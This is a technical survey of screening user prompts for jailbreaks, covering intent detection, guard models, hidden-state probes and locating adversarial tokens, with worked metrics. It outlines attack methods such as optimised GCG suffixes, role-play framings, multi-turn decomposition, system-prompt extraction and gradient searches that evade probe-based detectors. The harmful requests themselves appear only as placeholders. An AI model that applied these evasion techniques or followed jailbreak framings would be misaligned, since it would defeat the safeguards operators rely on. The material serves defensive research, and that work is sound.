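# Layered screening of jailbreak prompts: detecting intent, locating adversarial tokens and analysing syntax

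## Jailbreak prompts and the screening of user input

A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a language model break rules set by its training or by the company that runs it. Operators of chat models often put a filter in front of the model to catch such prompts before it answers. A layered filter checks whether the prompt as a whole has a malicious purpose, identifies which words carry the attack, and looks for signs of manipulation in the grammar or structure that the meaning does not show.

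Before a chat model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into a sequence of numbers, as the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) explains. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any nonsense the user adds to the end of it all reach the model in the same sequence of tokens.

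Models learn from vast amounts of text, some of it harmful. Developers therefore train them further before release, using example refusals and human ratings of answers, to refuse requests that the developer's policy forbids. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) survey this training and the ways around it in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute jailbreaks to the competition between safety and usefulness, and note that safety training has worked for natural inputs but failed for adversarial ones. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters, cite earlier work showing that models are also vulnerable to inputs unlike those they met in training. An attacker can keep trying unfamiliar wordings until one works.

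### Where the filter sits

An input filter screens the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter may screen the model's answer before it reaches the user. Some detectors instead read the model's internal signals while it runs. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) lists Llama Guard, SelfDefend and GuardReasoner among the input filters; each uses a separate language model to classify the request.

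With an input filter in place, an attack succeeds only if the filter allows the prompt and the model then produces the harmful answer. *DoubtProbe* (2026) points out that the prompt must therefore get past the filter while keeping enough of its harmful intent for the model to act on. This limits how heavily an attacker can disguise a request, because a request that no filter can recognise may also be one that the model cannot understand.

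The filter has mostly just the text to work with. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of small open classifiers, describes the input as a plain string and the output as a label, "benign" or "malicious". The classifiers take 512 tokens at a time, or about 380 English words. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel, which means each segment is classified without the context of the rest of the prompt.

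The filter often does not receive the system prompt, which may be the only record of what kind of assistant the user is talking to. A question about lethal drug doses is routine for a hospital pharmacy's assistant but alarming when put to a homework helper.

A text-only filter usually has no access to the model's internals either. Candogan and colleagues built a detector that classifies a prompt from the model's scores for the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer, and a text-only filter has to work without these scores. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) argues for detectors that use internal signals because many jailbreaks keep the harmful intent but change the wording and structure, which makes surface cues unreliable. It also warns that the behaviour of internal detectors may depend on the data used to calibrate them. A text filter, however, works in front of any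 model, including one that the operator rents from another company and cannot inspect, and it can stop a prompt before the model does any computation on it.

### What four attacks leave behind

Take a user who wants an answer to [forbidden request] and knows that the model will refuse the bare question.

An attacker can append an optimised suffix to a forbidden request. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. A program adds a string of tokens after the request, uses the model's gradients to find token replacements that make a compliant answer more probable, keeps the best replacement and repeats the process. According to Yi and colleagues, the resulting suffixes transfer well to commercial models whose internals the attacker cannot read.

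A finished GCG prompt is an ordinary sentence followed by a short stretch of gibberish, which makes the attack easier for a filter to detect. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000 (perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model). The strings are also brittle. The same paper cites a defence that randomly edits a tenth of the characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the answers, which brought GCG's success rate below 1%. AutoDAN, a later method, optimises its suffixes for readability as well as compliance, and Yi and colleagues report that these can get past perplexity filters.

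In a fluent jailbreak, the user may write a story in which a character who recognises no rules explains [forbidden request], or set up a hypothetical case in which answering seems justified. Pratap and colleagues define such prompts by two properties: their perplexity is in the range of ordinary text, and removing any one compact run of tokens would not stop them from working. Detection therefore has to rely on the meaning of the whole prompt and perhaps on its arrangement, with a persona, a scenario, rules for how the persona must reply, and the request somewhere inside.

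In multi-turn decomposition, the user spreads a forbidden request over a conversation. The first message asks for background, later messages ask for one detail each, and the answers together amount to what the model would have refused. *SoK* (Hong, Wu et al., 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, distinguishes this from gradual escalation, where each message goes a little further than the one before. If every message is harmless by itself, a filter that receives one message at a time has no evidence of the attack. Only a filter that keeps the history can detect where the conversation is heading.

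An attacker may target the system prompt itself. [forbidden request] is then a request for the operator's hidden text, which the user may disguise as a formatting task or a sentence for the model to complete. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) includes such requests in its taxonomy of jailbreaks. They also help attackers with other aims, since the hidden text may contain the rules that the next prompt has to get round. Hong and colleagues name both prompt theft and persistent jailbreaks as consequences of extraction. An extraction string tends to refer to parts of the conversation, such as instructions, roles or the text before the user's first message. It need not mention a dangerous topic, so a filter for weapons, drugs and abuse may miss it.

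### Harmful and adversarial are different things

The content of a request is separate from its phrasing. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built the training data for their open filter around this distinction, which gives a grid of four cells.

| | Plain wording | Manipulated wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | [forbidden request], asked outright | A story whose lawless narrator explains [forbidden request] |
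| Harmless request | "How to kill a Python process?" | The same story, except that the narrator explains how to bake bread |

The Python question, which is about stopping a program, comes from WildGuard. Dataset builders produce prompts like the bread story in bulk. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes rewriting harmless requests with tactics mined from real jailbreaks, because a model trained only on harmful examples in that style may start to refuse the style itself. WildGuard's training data were built the same way and contain 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless synthetic prompts in manipulated wording. On those prompts, a classifier that could recognise only manipulation would identify harm no better than chance.

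Length is a cruder example of the same problem. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that direct harmful requests from HarmBench, a common test set, average about 18 tokens. Harmful requests in manipulated wording, from another set, average about 142 tokens, and harmless ones in manipulated wording about 191. A filter could therefore separate manipulated prompts from direct ones fairly well by counting tokens, but if it treated long prompts as harmful, it would flag the harmless manipulated prompts most often.

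Detectors target different parts of the grid, and their names do not always make this clear. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful", which covers the right-hand column. WildGuard's prompt classifier detects harmful requests, which make up the top row. The jailbreak criterion in *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) requires an attempt to bypass safeguards to obtain harmful content, so it covers only the top right cell. If the bread story tells the model to drop its earlier instructions, flagging it is correct by Meta's definition but a false alarm by WildGuard's. The two filters' scores are not comparable until someone has decided which labels count as correct.

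Error rates also depend on whether a prompt is harmful and whether its wording is plain or manipulated. In 2024 Rao and colleagues tested the open filters then available on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and found that they detected harm fairly well in plain wording but poorly in manipulated wording. Detectors that react to vocabulary can also wrongly flag harmless prompts in plain wording. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Newer work tests for both kinds of error. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) evaluates its filter, ARBITER, separately on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

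### Perplexity

To put a number on how strange a prompt's wording is, a filter can run the prompt through a language model and look at the probability that the model gives each token in view of the tokens before it. For a prompt x of n tokens, with the sum running from t = 1 to n,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

The same quantity is the nth root of one over the probability of the whole text. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2024) gives this form, which is easier to use by hand. If four tokens each have a probability of 1/10, their joint probability is 1/10,000, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as it would be with ten equally likely tokens.

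If the probability of one of the four tokens falls to 1/10,000, the joint probability drops to one in ten million, and the perplexity rises from 10 to about 56, the fourth root of ten million. If the same unlikely token appears among 39 ordinary ones, the perplexity is only about 12, so averaging over a long prompt can hide a short attack.

### Scoring a filter

Suppose a filter screens 100 attacks and 900 harmless prompts. Suppose it also marks suspicious tokens, and that 20 of the 100 tokens in one prompt actually carry the attack.

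| | Prompts | Tokens in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 18 |
| Adversarial but missed (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives, FP) | 45 | 7 |
| Harmless and passed (true negatives, TN) | 855 | 73 |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags: TP/(TP+FN) = 80/100, or 80%.
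- Precision is the share of flags that are right: TP/(TP+FP) = 80/125, or 64%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags: FP/(FP+TN) = 45/900, or 5%.
- F1 combines recall and precision in one number: 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) = 160/225, or 0.71.
- Intersection over union (IoU) compares the marked tokens with the true ones: TP/(TP+FN+FP) = 18/27, or 0.67.

IoU excludes the 73 harmless tokens that the filter correctly left unmarked. This is sensible, because a filter that marked nothing would still classify 80 of the 100 tokens correctly, but its IoU would be zero.

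Attack success rate depends on both the filter and the model. If 20 of 100 attacks get through the filter and the model refuses 12 of them and answers the other 8, the attack success rate is 8%, although the filter let 20% pass. Wang and colleagues report the share that passes the filter separately, as the pass guardrail rate, which is a better measure of the filter itself.

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only 100 of 100,000 prompts were attacks, the same filter would produce 80 correct flags and 4,995 false ones. Its recall and false positive rate would be unchanged, but its precision would fall below 2% and its F1 to about 0.03. F1 also depends on how it is defined. Candogan and colleagues use rates in place of counts, and by that definition the filter in the table would score 0.86 instead of 0.71.

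A filter can also have a high summary score and still be useless in practice. Meta reports the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On Meta's English benchmark, the first Prompt Guard scored 0.987 out of a possible 1, but it caught only 21.2% of attacks when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same false-alarm rate. The share of attacks caught matters more to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, though Meta measured all these figures itself on data that outsiders cannot check.

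Attack success rate is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Hong and colleagues argue that it is a property of the whole configuration, meaning the model, the attack, the defence, the set of prompts and the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. They tested the same attacks on five self-run models and six hosted ones. In 20.3% of cases, the self-run models answered the bare harmful request but failed to give a harmful answer once an attack had rewritten it. For the hosted models, the figure was 4.2%. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the model to understand, so a low attack success rate can reflect a weak model rather than a good defence.

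Hong and colleagues sort input detectors into those that infer the intention behind a prompt and those that analyse its text. A layered filter such as GuardNet does both, judging whether a prompt is malicious and what is odd about its form, and also tries to locate the attack. All three questions have clear answers when a forbidden request comes with an unreadable suffix, but there is no good way to locate the attack when the request comes inside a well-written story, because the attack is spread through the whole text.

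## Judging the intent of a whole prompt

Intent detection takes the whole prompt and returns a yes or no, or a score, on whether its purpose is malicious. It can do this without finding the words that carry the attack.

People often mistake simpler checks for intent detection. Keyword matching flags listed words wherever they occur. A topic classifier sorts prompts by subject, such as weapons or drugs, regardless of what the user wants to know about it. A manipulation detector looks for attempts to override instructions or disguise a request, whatever the request is. The table gives the likely result of each check on five prompts, next to the judgement an operator would want.

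| Prompt | Keyword matching | Topic classifier | Manipulation detector | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" | Flags | Passes | Passes | Harmless |
| [forbidden request], with mild words in place of the telling ones | Passes | May pass | May flag | Harmful |
| A lawless narrator explains how to bake bread | Passes | Passes | Flags | Harmless |
| A nurse asks which dose of a drug is fatal | Flags | Flags | Passes | Harmless |
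| A poisoner asks the same question in the same words | Flags | Flags | Passes | Harmful |

The cake question comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which calls prompts "pseudo-malicious" if they are harmless in purpose but contain words associated with violence, abuse or another forbidden subject. Another of its examples asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse such questions, and the paper argues that aggressively tuned jailbreak detectors make the same mistake.

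Harmful prompts can also use mild words. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) gives a tame example from image generation, with two descriptions of red-haired people enjoying themselves in a living room. The harmless description calls them friends and the harmful one calls them "hot". A keyword list that blocked the second description would also block harmless uses of "hot", such as in a weather forecast.

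### What text can reveal about purpose

No text-only filter can get both the nurse and the poisoner right. They type the same sentence, and a filter that receives only the sentence must give both the same score. More training data would not help. The best score that such a filter could return is the share of people sending text x who have a malicious purpose m:

P(m | x) = P(x | m) · P(m) / [ P(x | m) · P(m) + P(x | not m) · P(not m) ]

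Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask about the fatal dose means harm. The score is then 0.001 for the nurse and for the poisoner. Whether to block the question depends on what each mistake costs. If answering a malicious user does harm H, and refusing a harmless one does harm B, then blocking is worthwhile when

P(m | x) · H > (1 − P(m | x)) · B

With a score of 0.001, H would have to be more than 999 times B. An operator might accept that ratio for instructions that could kill thousands of people, but not for a dose found in any pharmacology handbook. This is a judgement about the likely use of the answer, so "intent detection" is a slightly overstated name.

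A system prompt like the hospital pharmacy's would lower P(m) if the filter received it. Users can also supply context, but the filter can't check it. A shoplifter, for example, could claim to own a shop. *SAID* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much unverified claims affect refusals by Guanaco, an open model from 2023. The model refused 88.7% of harmful requests when each began with a statement that the user was a child, and 80.3% when the user claimed to be an adult.

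Most detectors try to identify the underlying request in a disguised prompt rather than the sender's motives. This is a more modest goal, and the text usually does contain the answer. The result is also easier to check, because builders of jailbreak datasets often start with a plain harmful request and rewrite it, which leaves them with a record of the request behind each disguised prompt.

### Stating the purpose before answering

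Zhang and colleagues published Intention Analysis in 2024. The method needs no training, only two extra prompts to the protected model. At the first prompt, the model states the essential intention behind the user's message, focusing on safety, ethics and legality, without answering the message. At the second, it answers based on that statement and within its safety rules. A version that uses less computation puts both instructions in one prompt.

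If x is the user's message, i the statement of intent and r the reply, the probability of a given outcome is

P(i, r | x) = P(i | x) · P(r | x, i)

An attack can therefore succeed when the model misstates the prompt's intent, or when it states the intent correctly but still gives a harmful reply. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, found cases of both. One prompt presented [forbidden request] as urgent plot research for a gravely ill novelist. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, stated that the purpose was storytelling, added a remark about ethics and legality, and gave the instructions. In another case, a Llama model that the attackers had retrained on harmful answers stated the harmful purpose correctly and then complied.

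Yeo and colleagues' own method, Intent-FT, trains the model to state the purpose instead of merely asking it to. It works as follows:

1. The developer takes 100 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset behind *WildTeaming at Scale*, each with the bare harmful request that it disguises.
2. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3, receives both versions. It writes a passage that reasons from the disguised prompt to the bare request, and then a safe reply.
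3. The teacher also writes a passage on the purpose of 500 harmless prompts, each followed by a normal answer.
4. The developer fine-tunes the protected model on all 600 examples, for five passes, to produce the passage and then the reply.
5. In use, software adds an opening tag after every user message, which makes the model begin with its statement of purpose.

The passages describe what the user wants without labelling the prompt "safe" or "harmful". Yeo and colleagues left out these labels because mislabelling a harmless prompt would lead directly to a refusal.

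The tests covered three models and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. In PAIR, an attacker model uses the target's last response to rewrite the whole prompt. DeepInception puts the request inside a fixed template of nested stories. Adaptive Attack combines a hand-written template with an optimised suffix, and prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer.

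| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| | DeepInception | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| | Adaptive Attack | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| | Prefilling | 41% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| | DeepInception | 63% | 0% | 6% |
| | Adaptive Attack | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| | Prefilling | 56% | 36% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
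| | DeepInception | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| | Adaptive Attack | 63% | 48% | 0% |

PAIR was a harder test than its figures suggest, because the attacker had up to 45 tries at each request and needed only one success. The figures for Adaptive Attack probably overstate how well Intent-FT resists it. That attack normally improves its suffix by tracking the probability of a compliant first word, but an Intent-FT model always begins with a statement of purpose. Yeo and colleagues therefore had to replace this signal with a search for refusal phrases in the response, which gives the attacker much less information. A better-designed attack might succeed more often. Yeo and colleagues also left out GCG, AutoDAN and encoded requests, because these succeeded less than half the time even without a defence.

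The evidence favours Intent-FT on harmless prompts. Yeo and colleagues used 250 questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one asking how to "smash" an exam. Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer of them with Intent-FT than with no defence, while Intention Analysis made the models refuse more. Yeo and colleagues attribute this increase to its repeated safety reminders. However, Intent-FT training lowered Llama's score by 4.8 percentage points on a test of science questions and by about 2 on school mathematics, though it did not lower Qwen's score on either.

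Intent-FT changes the protected model, so an operator could not use it as a filter in front of someone else's system. Chen and colleagues' SAID needs no training, but it also runs on the protected model. In the first step, called distillation, the model condenses the user's message to one sentence stating its real goal, under instructions to ignore stories, justifications and examples. If the message is longer than 500 tokens, the software splits it into sections and the model condenses each one separately. The instructions, unlike those in Intention Analysis, do not mention safety, because safety reminders tend to make a model refuse too much.

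SAID then probes each condensed request. It adds a short prefix, such as "Can I" or "Teach me how to", sends the result to the model and checks whether the model refuses. Chen and colleagues tried 16 prefixes and chose the best for each model on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, looking for one that raised refusals of harmful requests without spoiling answers to harmless ones. In the last step, conservative aggregation, a single refusal is enough to block the whole message:

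D = R₁ or R₂ or … or Rₖ

where Rⱼ is true if the model refused condensed request j. If it refused none of them, the original message goes through with all its wrapping.

The rule favours safety but causes some extra false alarms. "Can I" left 99% of harmless requests unharmed on Guanaco, a false alarm rate of 1%. If a harmless message yielded three condensed requests and the errors were independent, SAID would block it 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of the time. The check for refusals is also crude. It searches the start of the reply for listed phrases, including the word "cannot" on its own, which can easily occur in a helpful answer.

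Chen and colleagues tested six attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception. They report the mean harm of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and a quality score for answers to 800 ordinary prompts, where higher is better.

| Model | Harm: no defence | Harm: Intention Analysis | Harm: SAID | Quality: no defence | Quality: Intention Analysis | Quality: SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
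| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.33 | 3.76 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.01 | 3.61 | 3.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 2.26 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.28 | 3.39 |

Different attack success rates can produce the same mean harm score. Guanaco's 1.27 could mean that about 7% of answers scored 5 and the rest 1, or that 27% scored 2 and the rest 1, which are very different results for an operator. Frequent refusals of harmless prompts would lower the quality scores, but those scores don't measure the refusal rate directly. On three of the four models, SAID's main advantage over Intention Analysis is that it does less damage to ordinary answers. It is also faster. On Vicuna-7B, it raised the time per token by about a third, while Intention Analysis more than doubled it. All four models date from 2023, and Llama 2 resisted most of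 the attacks without a defence. On the newer Llama-3-8B, both methods reduced mean harm to 1.00 on all four attacks tested.

### Guard models

An operator who cannot or does not want to burden the protected model can use a separate guard model. Llama Guard and WildGuard are of this type, and GuardNet's prompt-level detector and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also learn from labelled examples. The developer collects prompts, labels each one according to a written policy, and trains a model to predict the label. If y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the model's estimate of the probability of harm, training usually minimises the average of

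−[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

over all the examples. A confident mistake costs much more than a hesitant one. The operator then picks a threshold and blocks every prompt with a higher p.

A guard model's judgement depends heavily on its training examples. If every labelled prompt about shoplifting came from a thief, the model would learn to block a shopkeeper's questions about it too. WildGuard includes harmless prompts in manipulated wording to prevent this kind of shortcut. The policy a guard model follows matters as much as the examples. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3-8B classified only 58.3% of prompts correctly on average over four test sets, but three of those sets come from research on image generators, and much of their content is sexual. The low score may reflect the difference between two policies more than the model's ability to recognise a disguised request.

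Yeo and colleagues ran a fairer test of that ability. They protected Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-Guard-3 or OpenAI's moderation service, and PAIR still succeeded on more than half the requests. Both classifiers received the model's answers as well as the prompts, whereas an input filter receives only the prompts. OpenAI's service also led to many more refusals on XSTest.

A guard model only has to classify prompts, not help the user, so a prompt cannot exploit the competition between safety and usefulness in the same way. Its developer can also retrain it after a new attack without changing the protected model. But guard models are often much smaller than the models they protect. If a user encodes a forbidden request in Base64, a scheme that writes data as a string of letters and digits, a large model may be able to decode it when a small guard model cannot.

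### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that avoids this mismatch by using the protected model's own processing of the prompt. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The probe takes the last token's hidden state as input. This state draws on the whole prompt, since the model uses it to predict the first word of the answer. A probe adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals.

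Liu and colleagues trained one probe for each layer. For a hidden state h, it computes

p(h) = σ( w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ )

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, σ turns the result into a probability, and training sets W₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂. They then rewrote harmful prompts with irrelevant words, fictional framings and role-play, and recorded how each layer's probe responded. No probe detected every kind of rewrite, and probes on neighbouring layers tended to miss the same ones.

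The Sentinel detector therefore combines layers that make different errors. The selection procedure starts with the layer whose probe best separates the training prompts. It adds the next best layer only if that layer's pattern of responses differs enough from those already chosen, and ends up with five to eight layers. A final classifier takes the hidden states of all these layers at once. It adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt.

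The tests covered seven open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the six smaller models, Sentinel's accuracy averaged 90.5% to 93.7% across four test sets. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models outright whether the prompts were harmful, their accuracy was 64.7% to 81.5%. On a separate collection of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, Sentinel scored 91.2%, compared with 71.8% for the best of three rival detectors that also use internal signals.

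These accuracies do not show the attack success rate with and without Sentinel, or the share of harmless prompts it would block. The 91.2% is recall, since every prompt in that collection is an attack. On the most varied of the four test sets, which includes tweets, Sentinel reached 84.4% accuracy with Qwen3-4B, but its area under the curve was only 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50.

Sentinel's 1,000 harmful training prompts described explicit pictures, and its 1,000 harmless ones described home scenes. That contrast teaches a classifier to recognise sexual content, which is a topic rather than an intent. The result on jailbreak prompts suggests that Sentinel learned something more general, but training on home scenes is poor preparation for classifying a harmless question about poison.

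Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for internal signs of jailbreaks in eight models. They stacked the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional array (prompts, token positions and hidden-state dimensions) and used a standard decomposition to reduce each prompt to 20 numbers per layer. A simple classifier could then reliably separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, even in early layers. It also worked on base models, which have had no safety training, so the signal cannot depend on learned refusal. It may well reflect manipulated wording, because the training labels separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, not harmful requests from harmless ones.

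Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifier to interfere with attacks. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training and skipped any layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak was above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless ones. Gibberish responses and jailbreaks that would have failed anyway both counted as successful defences. Most of the 22 misses were role-play prompts that kept repeating the persona's rules. The test included no optimised attacks.

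The manifold paper's main contribution is its handling of pseudo-malicious prompts. Its detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), compares a prompt's hidden states with those of a fixed bank of harmless prompts and records, at each layer, how close its nearest harmless neighbours are in rank. Harmless prompts stay among harmless neighbours throughout, whereas a jailbreak tends to start near known harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers, as its disguise takes effect. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks because it learns the normal pattern from harmless prompts and flags departures from it.

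*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports that, on Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and only 2% of pseudo-malicious ones. A detector that reacted to alarming words would flag more of the pseudo-malicious prompts than the ordinary ones. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a detector can catch attacks without relying on vocabulary, though it comes from an old model with unusually strong refusals.

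### Wording that misleads model and detector alike

A detector that has to identify the real request in a fluent jailbreak processes the same wording that misleads the protected model, often using that same model. It may therefore make the same mistake, and it adds no protection if it fails on exactly the prompts that fool the model.

With Intention Analysis, Qwen misread the novelist's request both when it stated the purpose and when it answered, and the method barely reduced the success of PAIR. SAID's tests of prefixes show that a little wording can sharply reduce how often Guanaco refuses. It refused 95.3% of harmful requests with no other disguise when the prefix was "Can I", 39.8% when the prefix began "Could you explain", and 20.7% when the prefix mentioned a creative writing project. SAID's probe may therefore fail if distillation leaves a phrase about a novel in the condensed request.

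Stating a request is arguably easier than refusing it. Many jailbreaks give orders about the answer, such as which words to begin with and which apologies to avoid, but those orders don't apply to a summary of the request. The request itself must remain recoverable because, as DoubtProbe points out, the model still has to act on it. Yeo and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They took PAIR prompts that had already drawn fully harmful answers from undefended models, added statements of purpose written by Intent-FT models, and tested them again. GPT-4.1-mini now resisted nearly all of them, and Llama resisted many more than before. Qwen often complied even when the purpose was stated, so misreading explained only part of its failures.

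Those statements came from models trained to write them, which suggests that training matters more than the task. The comparison between Intention Analysis and Intent-FT supports this, since both make the same model state the purpose first. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded on 89% of requests with Intention Analysis, which involves no training, and on 22% with Intent-FT, which does. The training prompts came from a different source than the attacks, so what the model learned carried over to new disguises. On GPT-4.1-mini, however, PAIR still succeeded on two in five requests after training.

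A detector can also use the model's hidden states, because the middle layers may still carry signs of a harmful request even when the answer complies with its disguised form. Liu and colleagues report that fictional and role-play wrappers reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of probes on the middle layers by only 6%. They caution that this shows only that features correlated with harmful prompts survive the disguise, not that the model understands malicious intent. That correlation is enough for detection until someone starts to optimise prompts against the detector.

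Someone with full access to the model can do that. The manifold paper attacked HiddenDetect, which measures how closely a prompt's hidden states align with the direction associated with refusal. The attack searched for a suffix that would both draw a compliant answer and reduce this similarity. It got a harmful answer without triggering the detector in 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. MTK did better against an attack designed for it, catching 85% on Vicuna-7B, though its own designers ran the test.

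Liu and colleagues found that a suffix search always defeated a probe on a single layer, taking 13 steps on average. Against the full Sentinel, the search succeeded in at most 58% of cases, because changes that lowered the score in one layer often raised it in another. This is an improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of over 94% detection accuracy under adversarial attack. The search also had an easier goal than a real attacker, because it only had to evade detection, not also elicit a harmful answer. The attack failed when Liu and colleagues also required the hidden states to stay close to those of a refused prompt, but a real attacker has no reason to accept that restriction.

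All of these searches used the model's gradients, which users of a hosted model don't have. These users would have to find a suffix on an open model and hope it transfers, as GCG's suffixes often did.

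## Locating the adversarial tokens

Localisation, unlike intent detection, returns a mask, a list with a one for each token that carries the attack and a zero for every other token. Researchers, however, use "adversarial token" in at least four senses:

- A changed token is one that the attacker added or altered.
- An improbable token is one that a language model would not expect at that point in the text.
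- An influential token is one that pushes the protected model towards a compliant answer.
- A concealing token is one whose removal lets a filter recognise the harmful request.

Suppose a user types a greeting that mentions the Welsh town of Machynlleth, followed by [forbidden request], and the model refuses. The user then adds a sentence in ordinary English about how the answer should begin, followed by 12 tokens of gibberish from an automated search. The chat software adds a marker at the end to show that the assistant's turn comes next. The table gives the likely marks for each part.

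| Part of the prompt | Changed | Improbable | Influential | Concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | No | The town's name | Unlikely | No |
| [forbidden request] | No | No | A few words, such as an opening "How" | No |
| Sentence about how to begin | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Gibberish | Yes | Most tokens | Some tokens | Yes, if removed together |
| The software's marker | No | No | Often | No |

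A filter that receives only the finished prompt cannot check whether the attacker changed a token. Researchers who have both the original and altered prompts can compare them, which is how GuardNet gets its training labels. If the attacker wrote the whole prompt from scratch, there is no original to compare, and the term "adversarial token" has no clear meaning.

The other senses depend on which model is used. A language model trained on Welsh newspapers would assign a higher probability to Machynlleth. Influence depends on the protected model, and concealment on the filter. If the filter already flags the full prompt, no token in it conceals anything. Concealment also tends to come from a group of tokens. Removing one of the 12 gibberish tokens may make no difference, while removing all of them exposes the request.

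These disagreements affect the scores. If the sentence about how to begin has 10 tokens and the gibberish has 12, the attacker changed 22 in total. A detector that marked exactly the gibberish would have an IoU of 1 against labels that mark improbable tokens, but only 12/22, or 0.55, against labels that mark changed tokens.

### Improbable tokens

Averaging a score over a long prompt can hide a short attack. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores each token separately and then looks for runs of unusual tokens.

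This method assumes that each token comes either from ordinary language or from an attack. For ordinary language, p₀,ᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to token i given the preceding tokens. For an attack, every printable token is treated as equally likely, so p₁,ᵢ is one divided by the number of printable tokens. A real suffix search does not pick tokens at random, but a language model gives the resulting tokens probabilities much like those it gives random ones.

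If cᵢ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for an unmarked one, the method looks for the mask that minimises

Σ −[ (1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁,ᵢ ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

The part in square brackets favours a mask that assigns each token to its more probable source. The λ term adds a fixed penalty for every boundary between marked and unmarked tokens, which favours contiguous spans. The μ term penalises each marked token, or favours marking if μ is negative. If λ were zero, the method would label each token independently and could mark the name of a small town. A very large λ would give every token the same label, making the method an ordinary perplexity filter.

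The arithmetic is simpler with a single score per token, the extra cost of marking it:

aᵢ = log p₀,ᵢ − log p₁,ᵢ + μ

A negative score means that the token looks more like part of an attack. The example below uses eight tokens with invented scores, and λ is 2. The first token looks improbable in any text because it has no context, so Hu and colleagues treat both sources as equally likely for it, and its score here is zero.

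| Token | aᵢ | Lowest total cost if unmarked | Lowest total cost if marked | Mask with λ = 0 | Mask with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
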